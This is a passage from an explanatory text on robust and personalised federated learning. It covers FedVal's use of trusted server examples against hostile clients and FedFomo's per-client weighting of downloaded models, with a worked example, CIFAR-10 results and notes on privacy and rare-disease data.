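FedVal also kept learning when 80% of clients were hostile, because the server's trusted examples do not depend on an honest majority. About ten examples per class were enough against the attacks tested on CIFAR-10. As with FLTrust, the difficulty is getting these examples. If J is the only hospital that treats a disease, the operator may have to ask J for them, and J could then influence its own score. FedVal can't reward progress on a class that is missing from the server's set.

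Clients could measure the class losses instead, as in FLShield, but only J could report on the tenth class.

### FedFomo: each client chooses its own mixture

The third remedy gives up the requirement that all clients share one model. In FedFomo, described by Zhang, Sapra and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with First Order Model Optimization*, each client tests other clients' models on its own validation data and combines the ones that help. Let $\theta_i$ be client $i$'s model from the previous round, $\theta_n$ a model it has downloaded and $L_i$ the loss on its validation data. The weight before rescaling is

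$$w_n = \max\!\left(0, \frac{L_i(\theta_i) - L_i(\theta_n)}{\lVert \theta_n - \theta_i \rVert}\right)$$

The client divides these weights by their sum and moves its model towards the others in those proportions. Suppose its own loss is 1.0. Model A has a loss of 0.6 at a distance of 2, and model B has a loss of 0.7 at a distance of 1. Their weights before rescaling are 0.2 and 0.3, so A gets 40% and B gets 60%. B gets more because it lowers the loss more per unit of distance. A model with a loss above 1.0 gets zero weight, and if no model helps, the client keeps its own.

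The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each client downloaded five models per round.

| Setting | Training alone | Plain averaging | FedFomo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 clients with two classes each | 92.7% | 57.1% | 93.0% |
| 100 clients with two classes each | 85.4% | 53.1% | 92.1% |
| 15 clients with five kinds of data | 76.5% | 32.1% | 85.1% |
| The same, but tested on shuffled kinds of data | 20.4% | 23.1% | 64.1% |

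In the first three rows, each client's test data resemble its training data, so a client with two classes only has to tell those two apart, which is much easier than recognising all ten. With 15 such clients, collaboration was hardly better than training alone. In the last row, the clients' validation and test data were often of a different kind from their training data, and FedFomo helped them find useful models.

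A client with unusual data no longer needs the others' approval, and a false test result mostly harms the client that produced it. But every client receives other clients' individual models, which carries the same privacy risk as in FedReview. In one experiment, adding noise during training limited the privacy loss for single examples to $\varepsilon = 1.7$ but lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 66.0%. Download traffic also increases fivefold because each client downloads five models instead of one.

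Without a global model, J's knowledge may never reach the other clients. If J's model has a higher loss on A's common classes than A's own model does, A gives it a weight of zero. A then can't recognise the rare disease when its first patient with it arrives, even though J can. A could avoid this by adding labelled examples of the disease to its validation data, if it could get them. A new clinic without any labelled scans couldn't choose among the models and would have no shared model to use instead.
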